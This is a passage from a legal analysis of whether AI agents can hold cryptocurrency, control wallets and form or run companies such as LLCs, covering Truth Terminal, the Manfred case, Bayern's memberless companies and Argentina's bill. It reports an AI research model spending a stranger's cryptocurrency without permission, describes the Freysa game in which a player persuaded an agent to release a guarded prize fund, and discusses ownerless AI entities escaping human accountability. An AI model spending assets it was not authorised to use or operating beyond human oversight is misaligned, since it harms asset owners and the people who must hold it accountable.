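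Unlike a bank, a provider can shut down the machine the agent runs on, but it needs a reason to check the account. Suppose the wedding photographer dies while her agent is running on a $40-a-month server. If she paid by card, the payments will fail once her bank cancels the card, and the provider will probably shut the server down. If she had left $1,200 in prepaid credit, the agent could keep running for two and a half years, and no general American law would require the provider to check whether she was still alive.

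## Cryptocurrency wallets: holding assets without an account provider

Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent keep money without a bank, for example to pay for a server it rents. Whoever has the secret key to a self-custody wallet can spend the coins, and no firm opens or runs an account. Customer identification rules apply to firms, so nobody has to ask who holds the key until the coins reach an exchange or another regulated business. Even an agent with no owner can use such a wallet, although it has no legal right to the coins.

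### How software makes a wallet

A cryptocurrency is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. It records which coins belong to which address, a string of letters and digits. The coins exist only as entries in the ledger, and a wallet is the program or device that stores the keys for spending them.

To create a wallet, a program picks a random number *k* between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷ as the secret key. It then computes a public key, *K* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve that everyone on the network uses. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can recover *k* from *K* in a practical amount of time. The address is usually a shortened form of *K*.

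To make a payment, the program uses *k* to sign a message that moves coins to another address. The other computers use *K* to check the signature, confirm that the coins are there and update the ledger. They check nothing about the signer, so they treat a program's payment the same as a person's. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes building an economy of independent AI agents on this feature, because anyone who generates a pair of keys can take part without a sponsor or government approval.

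American regulation makes the same distinction. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, a business that keeps customers' keys is a money transmitter, which must register and run an anti-money-laundering program. A company that only supplies wallet software is not a money transmitter, nor is someone who spends her own coins from her own wallet. The European Union's coming ban on anonymous accounts covers cryptocurrency firms, but not companies that supply self-custody wallets and have no access to the coins.

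Whoever operates the server an agent runs on can usually copy the machine's memory, including the agent's key, and empty its wallet. To prevent this, Xu proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. But if the operator switches the machine off and no copy of the key survives, no one can ever move the coins. A bank could restore a customer's access after a similar accident because it has its own record of whose money it is.

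### Truth Terminal and its keeper

The best-known example of a supposedly rich AI agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot made by the researcher Andy Ayrey. He trained an openly available language model on his own conversations with another AI system, Claude, and in mid-2024 gave it an account on the social network X. It posted obscene jokes and appeals for money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered it a grant and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin.

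In October 2024 an X user invited the bot to post a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT, a memecoin somebody had created in response to the bot's posts. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value rests on a joke or a craze. The bot's wallet came to hold about 1.93 million GOAT. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, notes that the bot became the first AI millionaire when the price reached $0.52.

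But Ayrey controlled the wallet. Strangers tried to trick the bot into sending them its money, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot "can only act through Ayrey". The Daily Dot had reported that Andreessen's bitcoin went "to the bot—or to Ayrey", and that it wasn't clear whether the bot interacted with the wallet at all. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey later stated that he managed the wallet, would transfer it to a legal entity "(trust or similar)", and would leave its holdings alone until a transparent process for governing them was in place.

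Ayrey also filtered the bot's posts and chose which messages it answered. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes steering the model by selecting among its possible continuations, and says it had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. The arrangement was therefore more like a man consulting a chatbot about money than a chatbot owning money, and Ayrey could have stopped consulting the bot at any time.

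Ayrey kept the bot's coins separate from another 1.25 million GOAT that people had given to him personally. Anyone could see the two holdings separately on the public ledger, but the separation had little legal force. Because the bot could not accept a gift, a court would probably have treated its coins as Ayrey's, unless the senders could show they meant him to hold the coins for some other purpose.

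### Why Ayrey set up a foundation

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's wallet and intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), he wanted it to protect the project from outside interference and provide legal and technical help. He saw the foundation as a short-term solution and ultimately wanted the bot to be autonomous.

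A foundation is typically an organisation without shareholders that holds assets for a stated purpose. Many countries treat it as a legal person, while in the United States the word usually means a nonprofit corporation or a charitable trust. Blake Dodge (2025) reported in the online publication Pirate Wires that Ayrey's foundation lets the AI enter legal contracts "with the help of human custodians". Strictly speaking, the foundation is the party to those contracts and the custodians sign them. The custodians can choose whether to follow the AI's wishes.

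The wallet had received and sent millions of dollars' worth of tokens without a legal entity. But while Ayrey held the coins, his creditors or the tax authorities might have claimed them, or his heirs might have inherited them. A legal entity can keep the project's money separate from its founder's. It can also employ people and enforce the conditions of a grant, which a key alone cannot do. According to ChainCatcher, the foundation had enough money to hire a team, make grants and buy computing equipment.

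A sale that month shows the limits of a wallet. The project sold some of its Fartcoin, another memecoin, to an anonymous buyer in a private deal, and the buyer promised not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. The ledger could record the transfer, but it could not stop the buyer from breaking that promise. Only a legal person could sue over a breach, and even the foundation would first have had to identify the buyer.

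The bot also repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, according to Blake Dodge. Ayrey could have accepted while he alone held the keys. Custodians who must spend the foundation's money on its stated purposes would normally have to refuse. The foundation therefore protects the bot's supposed interests partly by letting humans overrule the bot.

### "Control" under Article 12

The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code added Article 12, which sets rules for digital assets such as these coins. Most U.S. states have now enacted it. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 12-102*.

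Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include most cryptocurrencies, and treats control as a legal status as well as a technical power. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a person has control if the system lets that person enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record, prevent others from doing so, and transfer those powers to somebody else. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) gives the power to spend a bitcoin as an example of such a benefit.

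The person must also be able to identify itself as having these powers, but a cryptographic key is enough, so someone can have control while remaining anonymous. Every part of the test refers to a "person", however, and the New York State Senate's *General Definitions* gives that word much the same meaning as the uniform act on electronic transactions does, which probably excludes AI agents.

Suppose the wedding photographer puts $3,000 in a wallet for her agent to spend, and they both have the key. If the agent is her tool, its power to spend is part of hers, so she has control. She would normally still have control if she shared the key with another human.

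If a wallet requires both the photographer and a wallet company to approve every payment, each has control. If the company can move the coins without her, but she cannot move them without the company, her power is not exclusive and she does not have control. She could still have control through the company if it acknowledged that it held the coins for her. An AI agent could not give this acknowledgement, because the provision requires it to come from "another person".

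Control does not prove ownership. A thief who copies the photographer's key and moves her coins gains control of them, but the photographer still has title. Control matters mainly to buyers and lenders. Someone who pays for coins and obtains control in good faith, without notice of anyone else's claim, takes them free of that claim. If the thief sold the coins to such a buyer, the photographer could sue the thief but could not recover the coins from the buyer.

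### When someone takes an ownerless agent's coins

Suppose Juniper, the agent with no principal, has earned $50,000 in cryptocurrency by translating documents, and an intruder copies its key and takes everything. Juniper cannot sue, and under Article 12 it never had control of the coins, because it is not a person. The intruder is a person, so he has control as soon as he moves the coins to his own address.

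Somebody else might own the coins. A donor who had sent Juniper money could argue, by analogy with the void deeds, that the coins were still hers because a gift needs a recipient who can take title. A customer who had paid for a translation would have a weaker case, because she meant to part with the money and received the translation. Anyone who had started the agent or collected its earnings could claim to have owned it all along.

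If none of these claims succeeded, a court might treat the coins as abandoned property, which generally goes to the first person who takes possession of it intending to keep it. The intruder could then gain the title that Juniper lacked. No American court appears to have decided such a case. A judge might well resist rewarding the intruder, perhaps by looking harder for an earlier owner.

Criminal law offers a partial answer. Theft usually means taking property in which someone else has an interest, so a defence lawyer could argue that taking these coins had no victim. But an intruder who broke into a rented server to copy the key probably committed a computer crime against the cloud company, whoever owned the coins. If the government seized the coins as the proceeds of a crime, it could bring a forfeiture case that names the coins themselves as the defendant. Only someone with a legal interest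 in the coins could contest the case, so Juniper would get nothing back.

The distinction between control and title also applies when an agent takes someone else's assets. Ishtiaque (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*, reported that an internal research model had spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's test-network wallet without permission. The model's ability to spend the coins did not make them its own property or OpenAI's.

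### Van Loon and software that nobody can own

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the leading American case on software that runs with nobody in charge, also depended on what can be owned. It concerned Tornado Cash, a mixing service that pools many users' cryptocurrency and pays it out to new addresses, making it hard for outsiders to trace. In 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash for allegedly helping criminals launder money, including for North Korea. The sanctions barred Americans from using it, and six users sued.

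Tornado Cash worked through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out set steps automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the main ones. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the users argued that these programs were not property.

The district court disagreed. It deferred to OFAC's broad definition of property and found that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the programs because they brought it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024, holding that the lower court should not have deferred to OFAC and that property must be capable of being owned. Nobody could own these programs because nobody could exclude others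 from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). Even their creators had no control over them, as 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) notes. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

This reasoning does not apply to an AI agent merely because the agent has no owner. Something without an owner, such as a stray dog, can still acquire one, but nobody could have taken charge of the Tornado Cash programs. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the court's distinction between programs that nobody can alter and those that an operator can update or disconnect. An agent on a rented server belongs in the second group, because whoever runs the server can stop, copy or change the agent.

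The agent's coins are even less like the Tornado Cash programs in *Van Loon*, because whoever has the key can keep everyone else from spending the coins, whereas nobody could stop others from using the programs. The decision therefore supports treating the coins as property, but it gives no reason to think that the agent owns them.

The ruling is also narrow. It concerns what counts as property under the relevant sanctions legislation, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. It did not give the software rights or its developers immunity. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

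The statute might also not cover an ownerless agent's coins. The coins may be property, but the government can block them only if a foreign country or national has an interest in them, and perhaps no one has an interest in coins that nobody owns. The Treasury would probably reply that some foreigner had funded or used the agent. It could be right if it had enough evidence, but that evidence would also show that the agent had an owner.

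### Exchanges and the firms between wallets

Coins in a wallet can pay for a server if the hosting company accepts them, but they cannot directly pay a tax bill or a landlord who wants dollars. Somebody must first sell them, usually through an exchange, and an exchange that deals in ordinary money must generally identify its customers much as a bank does. Juniper could not open an account there, for the same reasons it could not open one at a bank. The photographer could open one, and her agent could then trade with whatever permissions she and the exchange allowed.

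Under the travel rule, firms must also collect information about many of the transfers they handle. In the United States, a firm that sends $3,000 or more for a customer must pass the customer's name and other details to the next firm handling the transfer. The European Union has applied its version to cryptocurrency since 30 December 2024, with no minimum amount.

The European rule partly covers self-custody. If the photographer moves €2,000 from her exchange account to a wallet she says is hers, the exchange must verify that she owns or controls it, because the amount is above €1,000. If Juniper sends €2,000 to a designer's account at a European exchange, the exchange must obtain information about who sent it. The designer may only be able to give the name Juniper, and the exchange could reject the payment or ask more questions. If Juniper sends the same amount to a wallet the designer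 runs herself, no firm is involved and the rule does not apply.

The designer may eventually want to change her coins into euros, and the exchange could then ask her about the money. The ledger is public, and exchanges pay specialist companies to trace where coins have come from. If exchanges refuse coins from a particular wallet, sensible sellers will stop accepting them too. These checks can make an ownerless agent's money less useful without anyone seizing it, but only if someone has a reason to suspect the wallet.

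### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

An agent that pays regular bills will probably choose a dollar stablecoin over bitcoin, whose price can fall sharply in a day. But a stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze it. The program that runs the token keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer from them. Once the issuer adds an address, the holder still has the key and can see the balance but cannot spend it.

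Issuers use this power on a large scale. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime, most of it since 2023. That was roughly 2 per cent of the tokens then in circulation. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025, makes this ability a legal requirement. Issuers of payment stablecoins must be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer, and must obey such orders. Foreign issuers must meet the same condition if they want American firms to offer their tokens. The Act also makes American issuers financial institutions under the anti-money-laundering laws, so regulators have proposed identification programs for them. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

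The issuer mainly identifies people who buy tokens from it or redeem them for dollars. Most holders get their tokens from somebody else, so Juniper could receive $5,000 in stablecoins from a customer without dealing with the issuer. The issuer can still freeze those tokens, because a freeze applies to an address and doesn't require knowing who has the key or whether the holder is a legal person.

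A human holder can challenge a freeze, because the Act requires that orders be open to review by a court or an agency. She could argue, for example, that the government had confused her wallet with another. Juniper would have no standing to object, and the tokens would stay frozen until a person with a claim came forward. An ownerless agent's stablecoins are therefore more exposed than an ordinary customer's bank balance. But an issuer freezes an address because of a court order or a suspected crime, and an agent that sold translations and paid its hosting bill might never give anyone cause for a freeze.

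### Wallets marketed for AI agents

Cryptocurrency companies see agents as a large future market. In March 2026 Brian Armstrong, who runs the American exchange Coinbase, predicted that more AI agents than humans would very soon be making transactions. On the same day Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, predicted that agents would make a million times more payments than people, and would make them in cryptocurrency. Both men have a commercial interest in that outcome. FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* summarises the argument that banks require identity checks software cannot pass, while a crypto wallet needs only a private key.

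The claim about keys is correct, but the comparison with banks is misleading, because an agent doesn't need its own account if its principal lets it use theirs. Replying to an earlier version of the comparison, dgwbirch (2024) pointed out that an AI system that cannot open a bank account can still use one. The payments expert Mike Kelly had already connected ChatGPT to his British account through open banking, which lets customers give outside software access to their accounts. The tool could check his balance, discuss his budget and make payments.

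Many wallets marketed for agents also depend on a principal. The payment company Skyfire gives each agent a wallet with its own identifier, but a business deposits the money, sets the limits and monitors the spending. Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026 so that agents could pay for computing, data and other services without a human approving each purchase. Coinbase keeps the keys on its own secured systems and lets the user set spending limits. Such a wallet is similar to a company credit card, because the agent can spend but both the provider and the customer can stop it.

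Xu, who wants agents to be independent of people, agrees that today's agents ultimately depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Businesses have a good security reason to keep it that way, because a supplier or customer might talk an agent into handing over money. In November 2024 the developers of a game called Freysa put an AI agent in charge of a prize fund, told it never to pay out, and charged players for each attempt to persuade it to release the money. The 482nd attempt succeeded, and the player won about $47,000.

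The case for cryptocurrency is stronger for very small payments. Xu notes that card processors charge at least about $0.30 per payment, while an agent might pay $0.001 for a single answer from an AI model. A thousand such answers, bought separately, would cost $1 plus $300 in card fees. Some blockchain systems charge a fraction of a cent per payment. However, this saving does not depend on identity, so the photographer's agent benefits as much as Juniper does.

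Some developers want to go further and let agents own wallets. BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with Binance, introduced "Non-Fungible Agents" in early 2026. According to FinTech Weekly, each is an AI agent that exists as an asset on the blockchain and "owns its own wallet". But a blockchain asset normally has a holder, who can sell it. A buyer would expect to get the agent's wallet too, so in practice the agent is part of what its holder owns.

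## Companies run by AI: the Manfred case and limited liability companies

A wallet can hold coins for an AI agent that has no owner, but unlike a company, it cannot sign a lease or sue a buyer who breaks a promise. American law lets software make nearly all of a company's decisions, as long as a person signs for the company at a few steps, such as when it is formed and when it opens a bank account. In May 2026 a small technology firm announced that an AI agent had completed all of those steps by itself. The agent may well have done the paperwork, but the published reports don't show that it owns the company.

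### ClawBank's announcement

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, which sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an American company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank's post cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, and that Manfred supposedly formed the company without any direct instruction. ClawBank also said that Manfred had a cryptocurrency wallet, an insured bank account and an employer identification number, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to businesses.

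Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation" (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). Manfred's account on X posted "I do not need permission to exist" and "I am the precedent" (da Costa, *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*).

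Outsiders can check very little of this. The Ohio registration is a public record, but the IRS keeps taxpayers' information confidential and banks don't normally discuss their customers. ClawBank is the only source for how much Manfred did without help. It was also promoting its systems in the same post, which said that other agents using them could now launch registered companies too.

### Who signed, who owns and whom the bank checked

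Aineko is a limited liability company (LLC), not strictly a corporation. The owners of an LLC, called members, normally aren't liable for its debts. They can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign the document that creates an LLC. The document must also name a statutory agent, who receives lawsuits and official letters for the company and has to accept the appointment in writing. The document doesn't have to list the members, so even the complete filing might not reveal who owns Aineko.

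The press accounts do not identify who signed for Aineko or who its member is. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, claims that no human signed the founding documents, but it reproduces none of them. Even if Manfred typed the signature, Ohio could attribute it to whoever was using Manfred, most likely Conder, much as contract law attributes a computer's order to the buyer.

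The tax number raises a similar problem, which BlockEden.xyz explains. The human "responsible party" named on the application must be someone with ultimate control of the business. If ClawBank named Conder or a colleague, the IRS regards that person as controlling the company. If it named Manfred, the application was inaccurate. The responsible party isn't identified in the accounts, but is much more likely to be a human, because online applicants have to enter that individual's own taxpayer number.

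They also don't name the bank or the person whose identity it checked. Under the federal rules on beneficial owners, the bank should have obtained the name of a human with significant responsibility for running the company.

Manfred can't be Aineko's member (owner) on any ordinary reading of LLC law, because a member must be a person. Aineko therefore either has a human or corporate owner that the press accounts don't identify, or has no owner at all. With an owner, it would be an ordinary small company staffed by an AI.

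### Doing the paperwork

ClawBank's technical claim is plausible because another firm, Meow, describes the same steps with an identified human owner. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder asks the AI model Claude to set up a business. Claude files the formation document with Delaware, applies to the IRS for a tax identification number and sends an account application to Meow, whose partner bank reviews it. Claude answers the bank's questions using what the founder has told it and identity information that the financial data company Plaid has already verified. The founder owns the resulting company, as she would if an accountant had filled in the forms.

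Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission in mid-2025 that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC. She pointed to the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Meow's example is consistent with that, because Delaware requires an "authorized person" to sign the document that forms an LLC but does not restrict who types it.

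An AI agent can run a business without being treated as its owner. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees, which is far more than filling in a tax form.

A company does solve the problem in the storage server example, where an ownerless agent placed the order and the dealer had a contract with nobody. If Aineko LLC had ordered the server, the dealer could sue Aineko LLC for the $6,000 balance, whoever or whatever placed the order. ClawBank later announced that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something," Conder said, according to Unchained. Assuming both companies exist, the contract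 is probably valid, but the parties are the companies, not the agents, and a human set the goal.

### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a company can operate without a human owner. He describes the method in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019). A founder forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular software system determines. She then transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company and resigns, leaving an LLC with no members.

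The LLC, not the software, is the legal person, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) argues that this is possible because a contract can attach consequences to anything a court can verify. An operating agreement could require a company to sell its shares when the price passes $50, so it could also require the company to sell whenever a certain program outputs "sell". If the program also decides what to buy, whom to hire and when to sue, the LLC gives it most of the practical powers of a legal person.

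The program can be simple. Bayern mentions an online broker of cloud computing, which would have been feasible years ago. The program does need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer in advance.

Few people would give away a profitable company, so deliberate cases may stay rare. Accidental cases are more likely. Suppose the wedding photographer had run her business through a single-member LLC. When she dies, the company has no members, and her AI agent keeps answering clients and paying suppliers in the company's name.

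### When the last member leaves

Most of the legal dispute concerns Bayern's final step. The uniform LLC act, a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. During those 90 days, the photographer's executor could designate a new member. If he did nothing, the company would dissolve, and he could wind it up by paying its debts and distributing what was left. By default, any surplus goes to the former members or their estates, so the agent would have no claim to it.

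Bayern treats the 90-day limit as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, like much else in LLC law. New York's statute gives the last member's representative 180 days to continue the company and bring in a new member, "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. On Bayern's reading, the agreement could set a period so long that the company would never have to dissolve. He adds that a short period without members is unremarkable, since the employees of a wealthy family's LLC might keep running it while the family decided who should join.

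Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who published a series of replies to Bayern, thinks courts would not allow this. As Bayern summarises the objection, a company with no members might fit the literal words of some statutes but would violate their intent and structure, so courts would stop it as they stop other technical abuses.

Bayern answers that company law has already accepted stranger arrangements. Lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a loophole. A 1938 law review article observed that hardly any American statute expressly authorised them, and that a fair reading of the usual wording would not even contemplate them. Courts accepted them anyway, and single-owner companies are now among the most common kinds.

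The history helps Bayern's argument less than it seems to, because judges gave up very little when they allowed a sole owner, who can still answer a court's questions, pay the tax on the profits and decide to close the business. Scherer's reading also fits New York's wording better, because the extra time there is for finding a new member, which implies that the company is expected to have one. Bayern has a stronger case in states whose statutes let the operating agreement replace the rule. No American court appears to have ruled on an LLC that somebody deliberately left without members.

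### Companies that own each other

A founder could avoid the question by making sure there is always a member. In Bayern's variant, she forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and she resigns from both. Each company then has one member, as the statute requires, and no human owns either. Delaware's corporation law prevents a corporation from voting its own shares through another company it controls, but LLC statutes generally have no such restriction.

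Another variant keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern (2019) compares a company with no members to one with thousands of members who can act only by unanimous vote. The two don't differ in everyday decisions, because the software would run both. Bayern notes that even Scherer sees nothing in the statutes that would obviously prevent such arrangements.

When something goes wrong, a powerless member can usually still ask a court to dissolve the company, on grounds such as illegal conduct, and the uniform act doesn't let an operating agreement remove that right. An investigator can also question her. If two companies own each other, there is no human member to petition the court or answer questions, so the state or an unpaid creditor has to bring a case.

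Finally, Bayern argues that a single permissive state would be enough. American courts apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its membership and management. In the Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he describes new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming, passed for companies that operate through blockchain software, as almost safe harbours for his techniques.

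The doctrine covers only a company's internal organisation, though. The federal requirement to give a bank the name of a human in control applies whichever state formed the company, so a memberless company might be valid in Wyoming and still be unable to open a bank account there. Federal tax law is another obstacle because its rules don't provide for an LLC with no owners. An LLC with one owner is normally taxed through that owner, and one with several owners is normally taxed as a partnership.

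Others read the statutes as Bayern does. In an op-ed proposing a Delaware law for AI-run companies, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez had doubted that an agent could start an LLC, but that doubt doesn't rule out an agent running an LLC that a human founded, as in Bayern's method.

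### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies with no human controllers would flourish first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because a program can't be sent to prison. A company would also give the program an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without anybody realising that a program was in charge.

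LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. Most of them don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Small jurisdictions earn fees from registrations and compete for them. A ban would have to be nearly universal to work, and any country that stayed out would profit. Bayern quotes LoPucki as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of his argument.

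That goes well beyond what company law can explain. Lacking a registered company would hardly stop an AI system capable of threatening the human race, and a program that wants to commit crimes can already receive cryptocurrency without one. Registration also creates some risks for the program, since a registered company has an address for lawsuits and assets that a court can seize, and the state can dissolve it. LoPucki is more convincing about concealment. A landlord will question an ownerless agent that introduces itself as Juniper, whereas "Juniper Translation LLC" looks like any other tenant.

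In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, adds that one AI agent could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability. He suspects that companies without humans may already exist, because few countries let the public see who owns a company. Knobel wants every company to have at least one human who is liable for it. Countries could require that person to live locally and to prove in person that they exist when the company is formed. They could repeat the check whenever ownership changes, because an agent could otherwise buy a company that someone else had formed properly.

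Knobel's rule would also catch companies that own each other, which have troubled investigators since long before AI. It would mainly burden honest founders, who would lose the convenience of registering online. The human might also be a stranger who was paid a few hundred dollars to sign and knew nothing about the business. Knobel accepts that the role could be nominal, but thinks it helps if the person is actually liable, since she then has a reason to find out what she is signing.

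### Boards that must include a human

Corporate law already has a version of Knobel's rule. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, and the model statute that many other states follow requires a board of one or more natural persons. A UK company can have other companies as directors, but at least one director must be a human aged 16 or over. Delaware's LLC statute requires no board, which is why Bayern built his argument on LLCs.

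Under an exception in the model statute, the shareholders of a private corporation can unanimously agree to do without a board. Bayern considers whether they could hand the board's powers to software. Perhaps they could, but he notes that the statute doesn't let them abolish shareholders, and a shareholder must be a person. An AI-run corporation of this kind would therefore still have a human or corporate owner.

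An AI system can make a company's decisions even when the director is human. Suppose the translation company were British, and its founder had appointed her brother as the only director. He approves whatever the AI system proposes, usually without reading it. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, so he is breaking the law. But the company still legally exists, and its contracts with customers and suppliers are generally binding.

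If the company kept trading after the brother should have realised that it could not avoid insolvency, a court could order him to contribute to its debts. It could also ban him from being a director for up to 15 years. A rule about directors therefore reliably ensures that there is somebody to punish, but whether that person monitors the company depends on how much they fear the punishment.

Under British law, a "shadow director" is a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow, and many directors' duties also apply to shadow directors. The translation company's AI system meets this definition except that it is not a person. A court might decide that the instructions were the founder's if she configured the system and her brother always obeys it, but if she has died, the company has no shadow director.

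### What company registries check

In American states, a filing office typically checks only that the form is complete, the company's name is available and the fee is paid. Neither Ohio nor Delaware requires an annual report from an LLC. As long as somebody paid the statutory agent and any yearly tax, the photographer's company could stay on either register for years after her death, even if it had dissolved in law.

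Criminals have exploited the trust that people place in these records. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme in which they altered or invented business registry records, then opened accounts at about 30 financial institutions in the businesses' names. All eight were human, but the case shows that an entry in a state register proves little about the people behind it.

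Federal ownership reports no longer fill this gap. FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from the Corporate Transparency Act in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent more than a year later. An Ohio company therefore did not have to report its owners under the Act by the time of ClawBank's announcement, although BlockEden.xyz treats the Act as one of Manfred's legal problems.

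Britain has gone in the opposite direction. Anyone forming a company there must supply the name and address of each initial shareholder, but for most of its history Companies House did little to verify the information it received. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before registering a company or joining a board. They can do this through a government website, which compares their face with an identity document, or through a supervised professional such as an accountant. Existing directors had to do the same over the next year, and the requirement also covers people with significant control over a company.

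Neither Juniper nor an invented director could pass this check. The check doesn't stop the translation company, because its director is a real man with a passport. Companies House verifies directors' identities but has no practical way to verify who or what makes a company's decisions.

### The "Global Shell Games" experiment

Many people form companies through corporate service providers, firms that handle the paperwork for a fee. Under international standards, these firms should identify their customers. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether they do and published the results in 2012 and then in a book, *Global Shell Games* (2014).

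The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing much about themselves. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries, and randomly varied the wording to compare the replies. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. In others, he either came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had links to a place associated with terrorism.

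Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identity documents at all. Obvious signs of risk often made little difference. Providers in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the standards than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, possibly because foreign governments had spent years pressing the havens to improve.

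The researchers stopped before buying anything, so these percentages describe emails rather than companies. Some providers might have asked for a passport later, and many never replied, perhaps because the request looked suspicious. The figures are more than a decade old, and Britain now verifies directors itself, whichever firm submits the application. They remain relevant to AI agents because the providers knew the customer only through email, and nearly half of those who replied were willing to go ahead without identifying him.

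## Argentina's bill for AI-run companies

Argentina's government wants the law to provide openly for AI-run companies, rather than leave them to rely on gaps like those Bayern found in American statutes. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would replace the 1972 companies law and include new rules for companies that AI agents operate. El Cronista explains that the present law requires a company to have people behind it, directly or through other companies that humans represent. The bill keeps more of that requirement than its publicity suggests. An AI agent could do all of a company's daily work, but a human or an existing legal entity would have to own the company, and a person would normally have to administer it.

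### Automated companies

Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's published draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Any type of company could qualify by declaring its automation in its bylaws and adding "Automatizada" to its name. An automated company would be a legal person, so it could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. If its AI systems harmed someone, it would have to pay from its own assets.

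A company without employees still has members, who own it, and administrators, who run it. Under the draft's definition, one or more persons form a company by agreeing to contribute to it, and the bylaws must identify those persons. Article 88 requires the administrators to be humans or legal entities. If a company serves as an administrator, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently and to share liability for what that human does. Administrators could let an AI system make decisions, but article 102 would leave them responsible for configuring and supervising it.

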